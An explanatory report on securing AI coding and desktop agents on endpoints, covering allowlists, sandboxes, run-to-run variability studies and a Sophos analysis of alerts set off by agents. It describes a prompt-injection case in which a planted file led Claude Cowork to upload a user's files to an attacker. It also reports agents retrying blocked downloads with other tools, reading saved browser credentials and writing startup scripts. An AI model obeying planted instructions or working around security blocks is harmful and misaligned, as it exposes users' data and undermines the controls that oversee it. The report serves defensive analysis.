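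An allowlist reduces prompts by listing actions the agent can take without asking. Unlike a classifier, it gives the same answer every time. But a narrow list needs a new entry whenever the agent tries something slightly different, so users write broad entries to avoid the upkeep. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule for shell commands. It adds that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow interpreters such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so allowing Python in practice allows almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python".

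Allowlists can also limit which servers an agent may contact, but an attacker can sometimes use an approved server to steal data. Claude Cowork needs access to Anthropic's servers to work. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's own Anthropic access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it was going to an approved address. Anthropic then added a check that rejects any request without the session's own token.

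This case also weakens one of a detector's better clues, a connection to an unfamiliar server. Such a connection might have exposed the hijacked agent in the supplier contract example, but here the stolen files went to the same company the agent contacts at every step of its work.

### Sandboxes, virtual machines and separate accounts

A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict a command and every program it starts. Typically, the command can change files only in the project folder and reach the internet only through a proxy that checks the destination. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs both limits. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send login keys to an attacker. Without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox by altering files, and then use the network anyway. Codex turns off network access by default, according to OpenAI's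 *Agent approvals & security*.

The agent can then do much of its work without asking, since the sandbox limits the damage. Anthropic reported 84 per cent fewer permission prompts in its internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that sandboxed agents at Cursor stopped 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures come from different products and groups of users, so they don't show which sandbox is better.

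Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown for OpenAI's own staff. Out of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. With Auto-review, the second model approved 713 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of the rejected cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

Haugland notes that a crude sandbox breaks ordinary work, because even basic steps in testing or building software can need unexpected privileges. Cursor's agent also tended to repeat blocked commands unchanged until the company rewrote the error messages to name the restriction responsible. On Windows, which NVIDIA's attack targeted, Cursor had to run its Linux sandbox inside a Linux environment because Windows lacked suitable components for a native sandbox.

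A sandbox may also cover less than a user expects. Like Codex's, the sandbox built into Claude Code covers only shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, and the agent's file tools and any outside tools run directly on the machine. To restrict those tools too, users have to run the whole program in a sandbox, container or virtual machine. The built-in sandbox also lets commands read files outside the project by default, so a hijacked agent could read saved keys unless the user has excluded them, and the network limit would have to stop it from sending them out. With any of these arrangements, the model provider still receives the files that the agent reads.

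A virtual machine isolates the agent much more thoroughly. It is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and programs inside it can access only the parts of the real machine that are shared with it. The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside one. It could access the folder the user had selected and Claude's own settings folder, while the user's credentials stayed outside. Anthropic chose this design because it couldn't expect office workers to judge whether shell commands were safe. The virtual machine removes most of the access in the table above, but a hijacked agent can still damage the shared folder or leak its contents, as the upload to the attacker's account showed.

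Cursor rejected virtual machines because they take time to start and use a lot of memory. Anthropic's Cowork stopped working altogether if its virtual machine failed to start, so the company moved the agent's loop out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside.

An organisation that contains its agents in a virtual machine also loses some of its ability to monitor them, because an EDR sensor on the laptop can't detect activity inside the machine. When corporate security teams asked Anthropic why their endpoint detection products showed nothing of what Cowork was doing, it explained that the sensor registers the whole virtual machine as one opaque process, so the process tree ends there. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

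Organisations could also give each agent its own account. The operating system would then block the agent from opening the user's files unless someone had shared them with that account, and the detector's record would show the agent's name instead of the employee's. But someone has to create the account, set its permissions and keep them up to date. Many tasks, such as answering mail, also require access to the user's own data. If the user shares everything, the separate account improves the record but does little to limit the damage. Cowork offers a partial version of this by giving each session a limited token, which can expire or be withdrawn without affecting the user's login.

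### Whether users accept the limits

Hand predicted that users would give up such limits to get a more useful agent. The figures on permission prompts support his prediction. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues describe frustrated Codex users who switch to full access, which disables the sandbox. The companies have also moved away from permission prompts. Since May 2026, new Cursor users have not been able to select "Ask Every Time" mode, although an empty allowlist has the same effect.

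Users seem much more willing to accept limits that don't interrupt them. In February 2026, about three months after Cursor began introducing its sandbox, a third of requests on supported systems ran inside it. By the end of April, Auto-review accounted for most use of Codex's desktop app within OpenAI, measured by the amount of text the model processed. Cursor reports that about 7 per cent of chats in its own Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once, whereas some corporate customers had previously seen roughly 40 per cent of actions blocked.

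A sandbox can make an agent more useful because the user can leave it to work alone for longer. Hand's prediction therefore looks too pessimistic about sandboxes, although his assumption that a safer agent is a less capable one is broadly true for prompts. His prediction may still hold for the office workers he had in mind, since nearly all of these figures cover developers and come from companies that sell the products. The pressure he describes has also affected how strict the sandboxes are. Cursor's can reach dozens of outside services by default, and Claude Code's can read files well beyond the project, because stricter settings would get in the way of ordinary work.

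An employer can require sandboxing instead of leaving the choice to each user. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex inside a sandbox, with a list of permitted network destinations and approval for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic lets administrators enforce Claude Code's built-in sandbox across a company.

Few organisations seem to block agents automatically when they go too far. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope, 11 per cent said their organisation automatically blocks the action. Another 38 per cent said it requires a person's approval, and 24 per cent said it requires a log entry. The survey covered business agents of all kinds, including those in cloud services, so it doesn't directly measure what happens on laptops. Token Security, which sells software for controlling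 agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

The most common answer was human approval, the control that performed so badly in Anthropic's experiment. The comparison may be unfair, because a person who is occasionally told that an agent has exceeded its scope will probably look more carefully than a developer who has already clicked through 50 prompts. But approval and blocking both require knowing that the agent exists. In the same survey, 68 per cent of respondents were highly confident that they could see the agents in their organisation, yet 82 per cent had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year.

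## Repeated runs of the same desktop task

Several research groups have given agents identical tasks many times and compared the runs, measuring the variation that Hand only illustrated. The agents do vary, and how much depends on the task and on whether the researchers measured results, steps or habits.

### Why the same request leads to different actions

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose an agent has to find a contract, and the model gives a 60 per cent chance to a command that lists a folder and 30 per cent to one that searches the whole disk. Over many runs, about three in ten will start with the search. The output of that first command goes into the prompt for the next step, so runs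 that differ early tend to keep differing.

Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the server takes the most probable token every time, so the same prompt should always get the same reply. In practice, replies can still differ because computers round their numbers, and a rounded total can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

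*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains how this affects language models. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the server groups the additions. The same request may therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on who else is using the server. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines another cause, which remains even when the server handles one request at a time. Servers store and reuse calculations for text they have already processed, and an agent gives them plenty to reuse because it sends a longer version of the same prompt at every step.

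These numerical differences are tiny. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they hardly matter for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, but have a significant effect between about 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token is less certain. Engineers can remove the batch effect, but the method is slow. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed an exactly repeatable answer cut the output of its whole batch by 56 per cent. This slowdown may explain why operators mostly reserve the method for debugging and verification.

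Other variation comes from outside the model. The screen may look slightly different, the request may have more than one reasonable meaning, or a step may fail and force the agent to replan. One agent in Sophos's alert data, for example, switched tools when Sophos's software blocked it.

### Success once and success every time

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) tests several of these causes separately using OSWorld, a set of Linux desktop tasks such as adding a row to a spreadsheet or brightening a picture in a presentation. At the end of each run, a script checks the machine's state and marks the run as a success or failure.

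The study distinguishes two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has succeeded in c out of n runs of a task, the usual estimates are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a, and researchers average the result over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, there are 120 ways to choose three runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is about 47 per cent. Pass@3 is 100 per cent because only two runs failed, so any three must include a success.

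Agent S3, a research agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, solved about 78 per cent of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but about 36 per cent in all ten. It therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others on roughly 42 per cent of the tasks, even though the request was the same each time.

An attacker who plants an instruction where many agents will read it needs only a few of them to comply, so pass@k is closer to the attacker's concern, while a company that gives an agent routine work cares more about pass^k. Detection engineers have a related problem when they test a rule by replaying an attack through an agent, since one successful test shows only that the rule catches that run.

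The amount of variation also differs between tasks. Over three runs of each task, GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6 per cent of runs and completed 45.4 per cent of tasks all three times. If every run had independently had the same 57.6 per cent chance of success, GPT-5 would have completed about 19 per cent of tasks all three times. It must therefore have been fairly dependable on many tasks and unpredictable on others.

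### Changing one thing at a time

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then changed the model's settings, the desktop or the wording of the request, and measured how many tasks each model completed in all three runs.

| What the researchers changed | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed sampling randomness | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% |
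| Changed the look of the desktop | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified the request | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

For the first change, the researchers set the temperature to 0 and removed the batch effect for three open models. Qwen became less reliable and the other two became more reliable. The researchers suggest that some randomness helps an agent adapt to small changes on the computer, which fits Qwen's result but not the results of the other two.

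With sampling randomness removed, Qwen succeeded in 29.3 per cent of single runs but completed only 16.6 per cent of tasks in all three runs. The two rates would have matched if the model and the computer had behaved identically each time. OpenCUA and UI-TARS had smaller gaps. The remaining variation presumably came from the desktop, where a window might open a moment later in one run than in another. Giving each model a fixed plan to follow didn't remove this variation either.

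An organisation therefore can't make an agent predictable just by lowering the temperature, and it may not be able to change that setting. For example, OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 required the researchers to use a temperature of 1.

The second change was cosmetic. The researchers altered the wallpaper, mouse pointer size, dock position, icons and time zone, none of which mattered to the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61.2 to 55.7 per cent, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's smaller drop could have been chance, and Kimi hardly changed. Employees' desktops usually differ much more than this.

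Clearer requests helped all three models. For example, "Make Times New Roman the default Font" could apply to the open document or to every future document, and a "note" on a slide could mean a comment or the speaker's notes. The researchers used the scoring scripts to help write the clearer versions, so some of the gain probably reflects a better match with the scorer rather than steadier behaviour. But office workers rarely write requests that precise, and an agent that guesses differently from one run to the next will open different files and change different settings.

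Even with clarified requests, the agents sometimes chose different strategies. When the researchers gave GPT-5 lessons drawn from its earlier runs, its rate of success in all three runs rose from 57.6 to 65.1 per cent after two rounds. Claude's rate fell at first and then mostly recovered. The researchers suspect that Claude tends to work through code, and that the program that wrote the lessons struggled to detect changes the code made off screen.

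### Coding agents at temperature 0

Coding agents also vary between runs. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) tests a system that inspects a web application when a coding agent's first attempt fails, then gives the agent feedback for a second attempt. The paper compares a run of MiniMax M2.7 with the system to a run without it, both at temperature 0. The feedback couldn't affect first attempts, yet the first attempt's result differed between the two runs on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 per cent). With GLM-5, the figure was 12.7 per cent.

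The logs showed ordinary causes for the differences between runs. In some cases, the agent contacted a test server before the server had finished starting, got an error and began to fix a problem that the other run never encountered. In others, a command timed out, or the computer listed files in a different order and the agent edited a different file first.

The 11.5 per cent figure overstates the number of separate differences, because the benchmark arranges its tasks in sequences and skips the rest of a sequence after the agent fails a task twice. In one project, seven tasks changed from pass to fail, probably because of a single early difference. Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to the tools, not the model's sampling, but both models ran on commercial servers, where temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies. Numerical differences may also have contributed.

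Comparable figures for newer models are hard to find. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 106 long office jobs in web applications. None fully completed more than 3.8 per cent of the jobs, and Opus 4.7 took 175 steps on average. These scores measure ability and are weak evidence of how closely a model repeats itself, although a job of 175 steps offers many chances for two runs to diverge. Newer models probably do better than GPT-5's 36 per cent on OSWorld's shorter tasks, but a model could succeed every time and still take a different route on each run.

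### From outcomes to routes

The OSWorld and WatchPoint figures describe outcomes, whereas a detector records system events. Two runs can start the same processes but end differently, for example because the agent typed a wrong number into a spreadsheet in one of them. Successful runs can also leave different records. In one OSWorld run, Claude had to turn off screen dimming. It opened the settings program, as a person would, but changed a setting with a typed command. On a monitored laptop, that command could appear as a new process with its full text, while a click on a switch might leave only a changed setting. A defender therefore cannot work out from the 78 or 36 per cent figure how many patterns a detector would need to cover an agent's behaviour.

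Studies that count different action sequences come closer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave agents 200 questions to answer from a small collection of documents and ran each question ten times. The agents had only three tools, for searching, opening a document and submitting an answer. Over ten runs of a question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different action sequences, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. Mehta also tested the models on 50 programming tasks with unrestricted access to a command shell. The models ranked in the same order for consistency, but their average run length varied about eightfold between models.

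In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), Yagubyan measured how consistently agents choose tools and, separately, how consistently they fill in the details they give those tools. Six models each performed 19 tasks ten times, using simulated tools for email, calendars, contacts and similar work. Depending on the model, the ten runs of a task produced 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences on average. On a scale where 1 means that every run was identical, the order of tools scored an average of 0.87, while details such as search terms and dates scored 0.69. For deliberately vague requests, the score for details fell to 0.52.

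In Yagubyan's experiment, 60 per cent of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps. Mehta found that Llama's runs first diverged at the second step on about half the questions, compared with only 4 to 6 per cent for Claude and GPT-5.

A coding agent is likely to vary more between runs than the 0.87 score indicates. Each of Yagubyan's tools does one job, so the tool's name reveals most of what the agent is doing. A coding agent does much of its work through a single tool, the command shell, where the command itself shows what the agent is doing. Two runs could use the same sequence of tools and have almost no commands in common. For a detector that reads command lines, the lower score is more relevant.

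Counting exact sequences can also overstate how much runs differ. *GraphACM* (2026) points out that one extra action makes two otherwise identical runs count as different. If an agent checks the current folder's name before doing the same work as last time, the count of distinct sequences goes up, even though a rule about the later steps would match both runs.

None of these agents took nearly as many routes as the 1,024 in the password-theft example, but ten runs can include at most ten routes. The researchers also kept the machine and the wording of the task fixed, while both might vary widely for an attacker's agent. The counts are still high enough that an ordinary second run may well escape a rule that matches one complete sequence, though not a rule that matches a step every route includes. Yagubyan's scores also suggest that rules should leave out details such as search terms where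 possible.

All of these results come from harmless tasks. Anthropic's phishing exercise is one of the few cases where someone repeated a theft, and the theft succeeded nearly every time. That is much more consistent than most OSWorld results, probably because the prompt spelled out what to do. The exercise doesn't show whether the commands were the same each time.

### Habits that survive the variation

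An agent can take different steps each time it repeats a task and still have recognisable habits. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) used such habits to identify the language model behind an agent. The aim was to catch operators who claim to use one model but run another.

AgentTrace has the agent copy an awkward piece of text exactly into a field that a strict program checks. Models divide text into tokens differently, so one model may copy the text correctly where another garbles it. If the text is garbled, the program returns an error and the agent tries to repair its entry, sometimes several times. For each candidate model, AgentTrace has already recorded how often one kind of repair follows another. It calculates how probable the agent's repairs would be under each candidate and picks the best fit.

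With six candidates, a random guess would be right about 17 per cent of the time. AgentTrace was right 96.0 per cent of the time after 50 tests, although the substitute models had been told to claim to be OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers ignored the order of the repairs, accuracy fell to 77.0 per cent. The repairs also helped distinguish two sizes of the same model, which divide text into tokens in the same way. Using the first error alone, accuracy was no better than chance for two sizes of Llama 3 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Adding the repairs raised it to 93 per cent for Llama 3 and 97 per cent for Qwen 2.5.

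According to Hand, repeated attempts are part of what makes agents look like intruders. In this experiment, they were also the best clue to which model was running. That is encouraging for learned baselines, which depend on such regularities, but the conditions were far easier than on an endpoint. An EDR sensor only observes, so it would have to wait for errors to occur naturally, and AgentTrace's accuracy with a single test was 65.2 per cent. The researchers also knew all six candidate models in advance and ran them with the same surrounding software, and the models were fairly old.

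For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 published agent runs instead of testing agents themselves. They analysed a sample of 27,803 runs, which covered 80 models and 50 harnesses. A language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, and other software measured the agent's choice of words. This gave 318 features, including how often a type of action occurs and what tends to follow it.

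After adjusting for the task and the harness, the researchers kept the 79 of 318 features that were stable within a task, carried over to other tasks and differed between models. They grouped these features into six traits. Two of them, "planful" and "deliberate", describe how an agent works, and the other four, such as "talkative", describe its language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful models.

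These traits are weaker than they may sound. The choice of model had to explain only 10 per cent of a feature's remaining variation, after the adjustments, for the feature to pass the test for differences between models, so a feature could pass even if most of that variation occurred between runs of the same model. The traits also describe averages over many runs, while a detector often has to judge a single session. Four of the traits depend on the agent's words, which an endpoint sensor doesn't normally collect, and the labels for the other two came partly from the agent's written reasoning.

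A baseline might still capture an agent's average behaviour on a particular machine, such as how often it starts new processes or retries a failed command. It would have to allow a wide range around that average, which would make an intruder harder to detect. It would also need to adapt when the model changes, because Zhao, Gao and colleagues found that newer models tend to plan more than older ones. The model usually runs on the provider's server, so the agent's behaviour could move away from the baseline without any change to the program on the laptop or its hash.

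Neither study tested whether these habits change when an attacker takes control of an agent. A hijacked agent still runs on the same model, so it may well plan its work and fix its errors much as before. These habits could help a company find an unregistered agent, but they would reveal little about whose instructions the agent is following.

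## One week of endpoint alerts set off by coding agents

The experiments that gave agents the same task many times measured successes and tool calls, so they don't show how security software would have reacted. A Sophos study of customers' Windows machines shows which Sophos rules fired over seven days in June 2026 on processes started by coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

All of these were behavioural rules, not file signatures, so the study bears on signature-based detection in the broad sense of the term. That sense dates back to at least 2000, when Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* defined signature detection as deciding beforehand which kinds of behaviour are undesirable and then looking for them.

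### What the rules matched

Sophos groups its rules by the tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. A tactic is the attacker's reason for doing something. The table gives shortened versions of MITRE's definitions and each tactic's share of the hits on agents.

| Tactic | What the attacker wants | Share of blocking rules' hits | Share of silent rules' hits |
|---|---|---|---|
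| Credential access | To steal account names and passwords | 56.2% | 10% or less |
| Execution | To run malicious code | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evasion | To hide, or to break the security software | 4.1% or less | 38.5% |
| Command and control | To communicate with machines already broken into and control them | 4.1% or less | 34.0% |

The blocking rules stopped the action, while the silent rules only recorded it. The two columns have different totals, which Sophos did not publish, so readers can't tell from the table whether execution rules blocked agents more often than they silently recorded them.

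Sophos counted machines rather than alerts, so an agent that sets off the same rule 50 times on one laptop counts once. This prevents one agent's repeated alerts from dominating the figures, but the shares don't show how many alerts an analyst would have had to read.

Each tactic label describes what an attacker would want from an action, and the agents presumably had none of these motives. Agents resemble attackers especially closely in command and control. In a typical intrusion, a program on the victim's computer contacts the attacker's server, collects an instruction, runs it and returns the result. An agent's harness does much the same with the model provider's server, although the user installed it on purpose. Sophos attributes the silent hits to network calls, child processes and command-line patterns that overlap with attackers' habits, but it doesn't say how much each contributed.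 Some attackers add to the confusion by choosing common network protocols so that, as MITRE puts it, their commands blend in with existing traffic.

The evasion figure is harder to interpret because Sophos's charts still use a single category for this tactic. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the catalogue split it in April 2026 into "Stealth", which means making one's actions look normal, and "Defense Impairment", which means breaking the tools that defenders rely on. An agent that turns off the antivirus software is much more worrying than one that writes an oddly formatted command, but the 38.5 per cent could include both.

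Another 4.1 per cent of the blocking hits came from Sophos's own "Disrupt" category, whose rules take effect when the product suspects an attack in progress. In every case Sophos examined, the agent was trying to run a program with a low reputation score, which roughly means that Sophos had little evidence from other machines that the program was safe. None of the programs appeared malicious. Coding agents are likely to keep causing these alerts, because a program an agent has just written has no history on any other computer.

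### What the rules assumed about attackers

The rule against decrypting saved browser data accounted for 42.6 per cent of the blocked credential-access hits, more than any other rule. One cause was GStack, a widely used pack of add-on skills for coding agents. Its browsing skill connects the agent to a browser running in the background. In the process, it starts PowerShell, which uses Windows to decrypt sensitive data stored by the browser.

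Windows decrypts the browser's secrets for any program running under the user's login. When Google (2024) added another layer of encryption to Chrome, it explained that the Windows feature protects saved data from other users of the computer, but not from malicious programs that run as the same user. Sophos's rule covers that gap, on the assumption that a program outside the browser has no good reason to decrypt those secrets.

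Sophos is right to keep the rule, even though GStack has a reason to decrypt the employee's data. The decrypted data is available to an agent that also reads web pages written by strangers, and a hijacked agent could send it to an attacker. A company that wants its agents to browse could probably give them a separate browser profile with its own logins. The agents would then not need to decrypt the employee's data, and the alerts would stop without a change to the rule.

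In another case that looked worse, Claude Code closed a user's running browser and started a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials. It also listed the entries in Credential Manager, where Windows keeps saved logins. The session was running with permission prompts turned off. Sophos says the listing alone would have been enough to get one of its analysts on a call. It offers a harmless explanation for GStack but not for this case. The assumption behind these rules is that someone who collects logins from several places intends to use them elsewhere. That may be wrong about a particular agent, but there is no way to check from the record, so these rules are also worth keeping.

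Codex's attempt to install Python shows the opposite problem, because its purpose was clear. The agent tried to download the installer from Python's official site with a Windows certificate-management tool that can also fetch files. Sophos blocked that attempt and several variations Codex tried over about ten minutes. Codex then switched to a second built-in tool, designed for transferring files in the background, and a different rule blocked that.

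Both rules treat anyone who downloads a program in such a roundabout way as an intruder living off the land. That was always a little weak for the second tool because, as MITRE notes, updaters and messaging programs commonly use the same transfer service. Sophos was more struck by the switch from one tool to the other after a block. Such a switch used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

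Sophos and The Hacker News differ over what to do about this. Sophos says defenders have good reason to flag switching between download tools, whoever does it. The Hacker News treats an agent's repeated download attempts as noise that a defender can usually exclude. A rule that ignored installers from Python's official site but still fired on everything else would satisfy both. Codex could have finished its work, and an intruder would gain little because outsiders can't normally put their own programs on that site.

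Cursor used PowerShell to write a script into the startup folder. The rule that blocked it treats any such write, unless a trusted installer makes it, as an attempt to keep a foothold on the machine after a restart. The file's name suggests that the script was related to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos didn't have its contents and couldn't confirm what it was for. This rule should stay as it is, because few coding tasks require a program that starts at every login, and a user who wants one can add it by hand.

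The rule that most clearly needs tuning is one Sophos wrote more than five years ago. It detects PowerShell whose text is assembled in an unusual way, which some attackers did to lightly disguise their code. The rule relied on legitimate authors not writing PowerShell this way. Agents now do so for harmless reasons, and Sophos has already narrowed the rule to exclude some of their output. Antivirus vendors had the same problem with disguised scripts before AMSI.

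These decisions follow the distinction between routes and unavoidable steps. Attackers can drop odd formatting without losing anything, but it is much harder to steal saved passwords without decrypting them at some point. A defender who narrows the formatting rule therefore still has a chance of catching the same intruder at the later decryption step, while narrowing the password rule may leave no other chance to catch them.

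A defender can also keep a rule but stop it from raising alerts. Elastic has a rule that fires whenever an AI tool starts another process, even for routine work such as checking which files have changed. Elastic advises analysts to treat these hits as background on when a process ran and what started it, until secrets, tunnels or startup items appear in the same session. Sophos's silent rules have a similar use.

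### The limits of the study

Sophos calls its study "a first-pass, short signal dump". It covers one week of Windows activity among one company's customers, and only activity that Sophos could trace back to an agent. That last limit probably excludes much of what an agent does by moving the mouse.

A more serious problem is that Sophos doesn't report how many machines ran agents, how many of those set off a rule, or how often people's own activity set off the same rules. Without the number of machines that ran agents without setting off a rule, nobody can work out a false-positive rate.

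The 56.2 per cent could represent as few as 41 machines, although Sophos doesn't draw this inference from its percentages. Its four blocking rules for credential access have shares of 42.6, 36.2, 12.8 and 8.5 per cent. The smallest counts that give these shares after rounding are 20, 17, 6 and 4, which add up to 47. By the same method, the smallest total that fits the published shares for the blocking tactics is 73, and 41 is 56.2 per cent of 73. Much larger totals would fit too, so the percentages don't prove that the sample was small.

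Sophos says the shift in what counts as normal activity "is not large yet, but the trend line is clear". A single week can't show a trend, so the claim about a trend must rest on something outside the published data. The study supports the view that agents set off rules meant for intruders. It doesn't show how many harmful actions would get past those rules, because it doesn't include actions that matched no rule.

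Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from companies that use Intezer, another vendor, which sells automated alert triage. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43 per cent, related to AI tools. Fishbein classed 94.1 per cent of these as noise, 5.8 per cent as genuine risks without an attacker, and 0.02 per cent, or roughly 15 alerts, as real attacks. The confirmed attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and Fishbein found none that an organisation's own agent had carried out.

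These figures suggest that most alerts about agents are false, as one would expect from Sophos's examples. For the noisiest rules, between 77 and 99 per cent of alerts were benign. Anthropic's installer for its Claude desktop program set off a ransomware alert at several companies. At one customer, a single rule produced 55 per cent of all "critical" verdicts in the data because a coding agent was unpacking files to set up its working environment. Sophos avoided some of that distortion by counting machines.

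The boundary between noise and risk depends on Fishbein's definitions, though. She counts an agent running with its permission prompts turned off as a risk even if it does nothing wrong, yet she also calls such sessions the largest single source of false positives. Her growth figures are also inconsistent. She reports a 685 per cent rise between February and June 2026, which is nearly eightfold, and elsewhere an 18-fold rise in six months. Both show growth, but neither is a safe basis for a forecast.

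Fishbein's percentages are shares of alerts, not false-positive rates. A benign share of 94 per cent means that 94 of every 100 alerts were harmless. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless machines, or harmless events, that set off an alert, and it can be tiny even when nearly every alert is false.

### How a small error rate produces mostly false alerts

In this invented example, a company has 10,000 machines, and intruders are on two of them. A rule detects 90 per cent of intrusions and fires wrongly on one in 10,000 clean machines. On average it produces 1.8 real alerts and about 1 false one, so about 64 per cent of its alerts are real.

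Now suppose that 2,000 of the machines run coding agents, and the rule fires on only 1 per cent of those. The agents cause 20 false alerts, and the other 8,000 machines cause about 0.8. The rule still detects the intruders as often as before, but only 1.8 of its 22.6 alerts, or about 8 per cent, are now real.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson applied to intrusion detection:

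precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of machines with an intruder, d is the share of intrusions that the rule detects, and f is the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of alerts that are real. In the example, p is 0.0002 and d is 0.9. Before the agents arrive, f is 0.0001. After they arrive, f is the average over both groups of machines, 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.0001, or 0.00208.

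Because p is so small, the result usually depends mostly on the second part of the denominator. If the company improved the rule until it caught every intrusion, precision would rise only from 8 to about 9 per cent, whereas halving the number of false alerts from agents instead would raise it to about 14 per cent.

Axelsson found the same imbalance in his example of a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even if the system detected every intrusion, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of the alerts false. At 100 false alerts a day, about 2 per cent of alerts would be real. He saw no reason for the problem to ease, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in attacks. Agents may well do the same, since one request can produce hundreds of actions.

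People make the problem worse when they stop trusting an alarm that is often wrong. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to draw on, so he used studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. In the invented company, less than half of the original rule's alerts are false, but the share rises far above half when agents are running.

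A rule with low precision may still be worth keeping. If each alert takes an hour to investigate, analysts spend about an hour and a half per intrusion found before the company adopts agents, and about twelve and a half hours afterward. That is still a small amount of work for a rule that catches password thieves, provided the analysts keep reading the alerts carefully. But an EDR product has many rules, and a company doesn't have enough analyst time to do this for all of them. Tuning the least important rules gives analysts more time to investigate alerts from the rules that should stay noisy.

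### Exceptions for known agents

A quicker remedy is to exclude anything a known agent has started from the rule. In the invented company, this would remove the 20 false alerts and bring precision back to about 64 per cent. But if one of the two intruders is working through a hijacked agent, the rule can't detect that intrusion.

The following table extends the example with a narrow exception, which is also invented. This exception ignores agent activity only if it meets a further condition, such as being a download from a trusted site, and it removes 15 of the 20 false alerts. The table assumes that the hijacked agent's activity does not meet the condition, and that in each case with an exception, other programs cause about one false alert.

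| Situation | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Share of intrusions detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 1.8 | 1.0 | 64% | 90% |
| Agents on 2,000 machines, no exception | 1.8 | 20.8 | 8% | 90% |
| All agent activity exempt, neither intruder using an agent | 1.8 | 1.0 | 64% | 90% |
| All agent activity exempt, one intruder using a hijacked agent | 0.9 | 1.0 | 47% | 45% |
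| Narrow exception, one intruder using a hijacked agent | 1.8 | 6.0 | 23% | 90% |

The company would have trouble noticing that it was in the fourth situation and not the third, because the missed intrusion produces no alert. In both situations, analysts receive two or three alerts on average and many are real, so the rule seems to be working well.

How much an exception hides depends on what it is based on. The Hacker News suggests three bases for exceptions to noisy execution rules: the agent's process and its children, the agent's working folder, or the reputation of the site it downloads from. The first offers no protection if the agent is hijacked, and the second is nearly as weak. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the attacker's code arrived with the project, so an exception for the agent's normal workspace could have covered it. The download site's reputation is a better basis, although sites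 where anyone can publish, such as GitHub, deserve less trust than a programming language's official site. A defender can also combine these conditions, for example by exempting a known agent only when it downloads a known installer from a known site.

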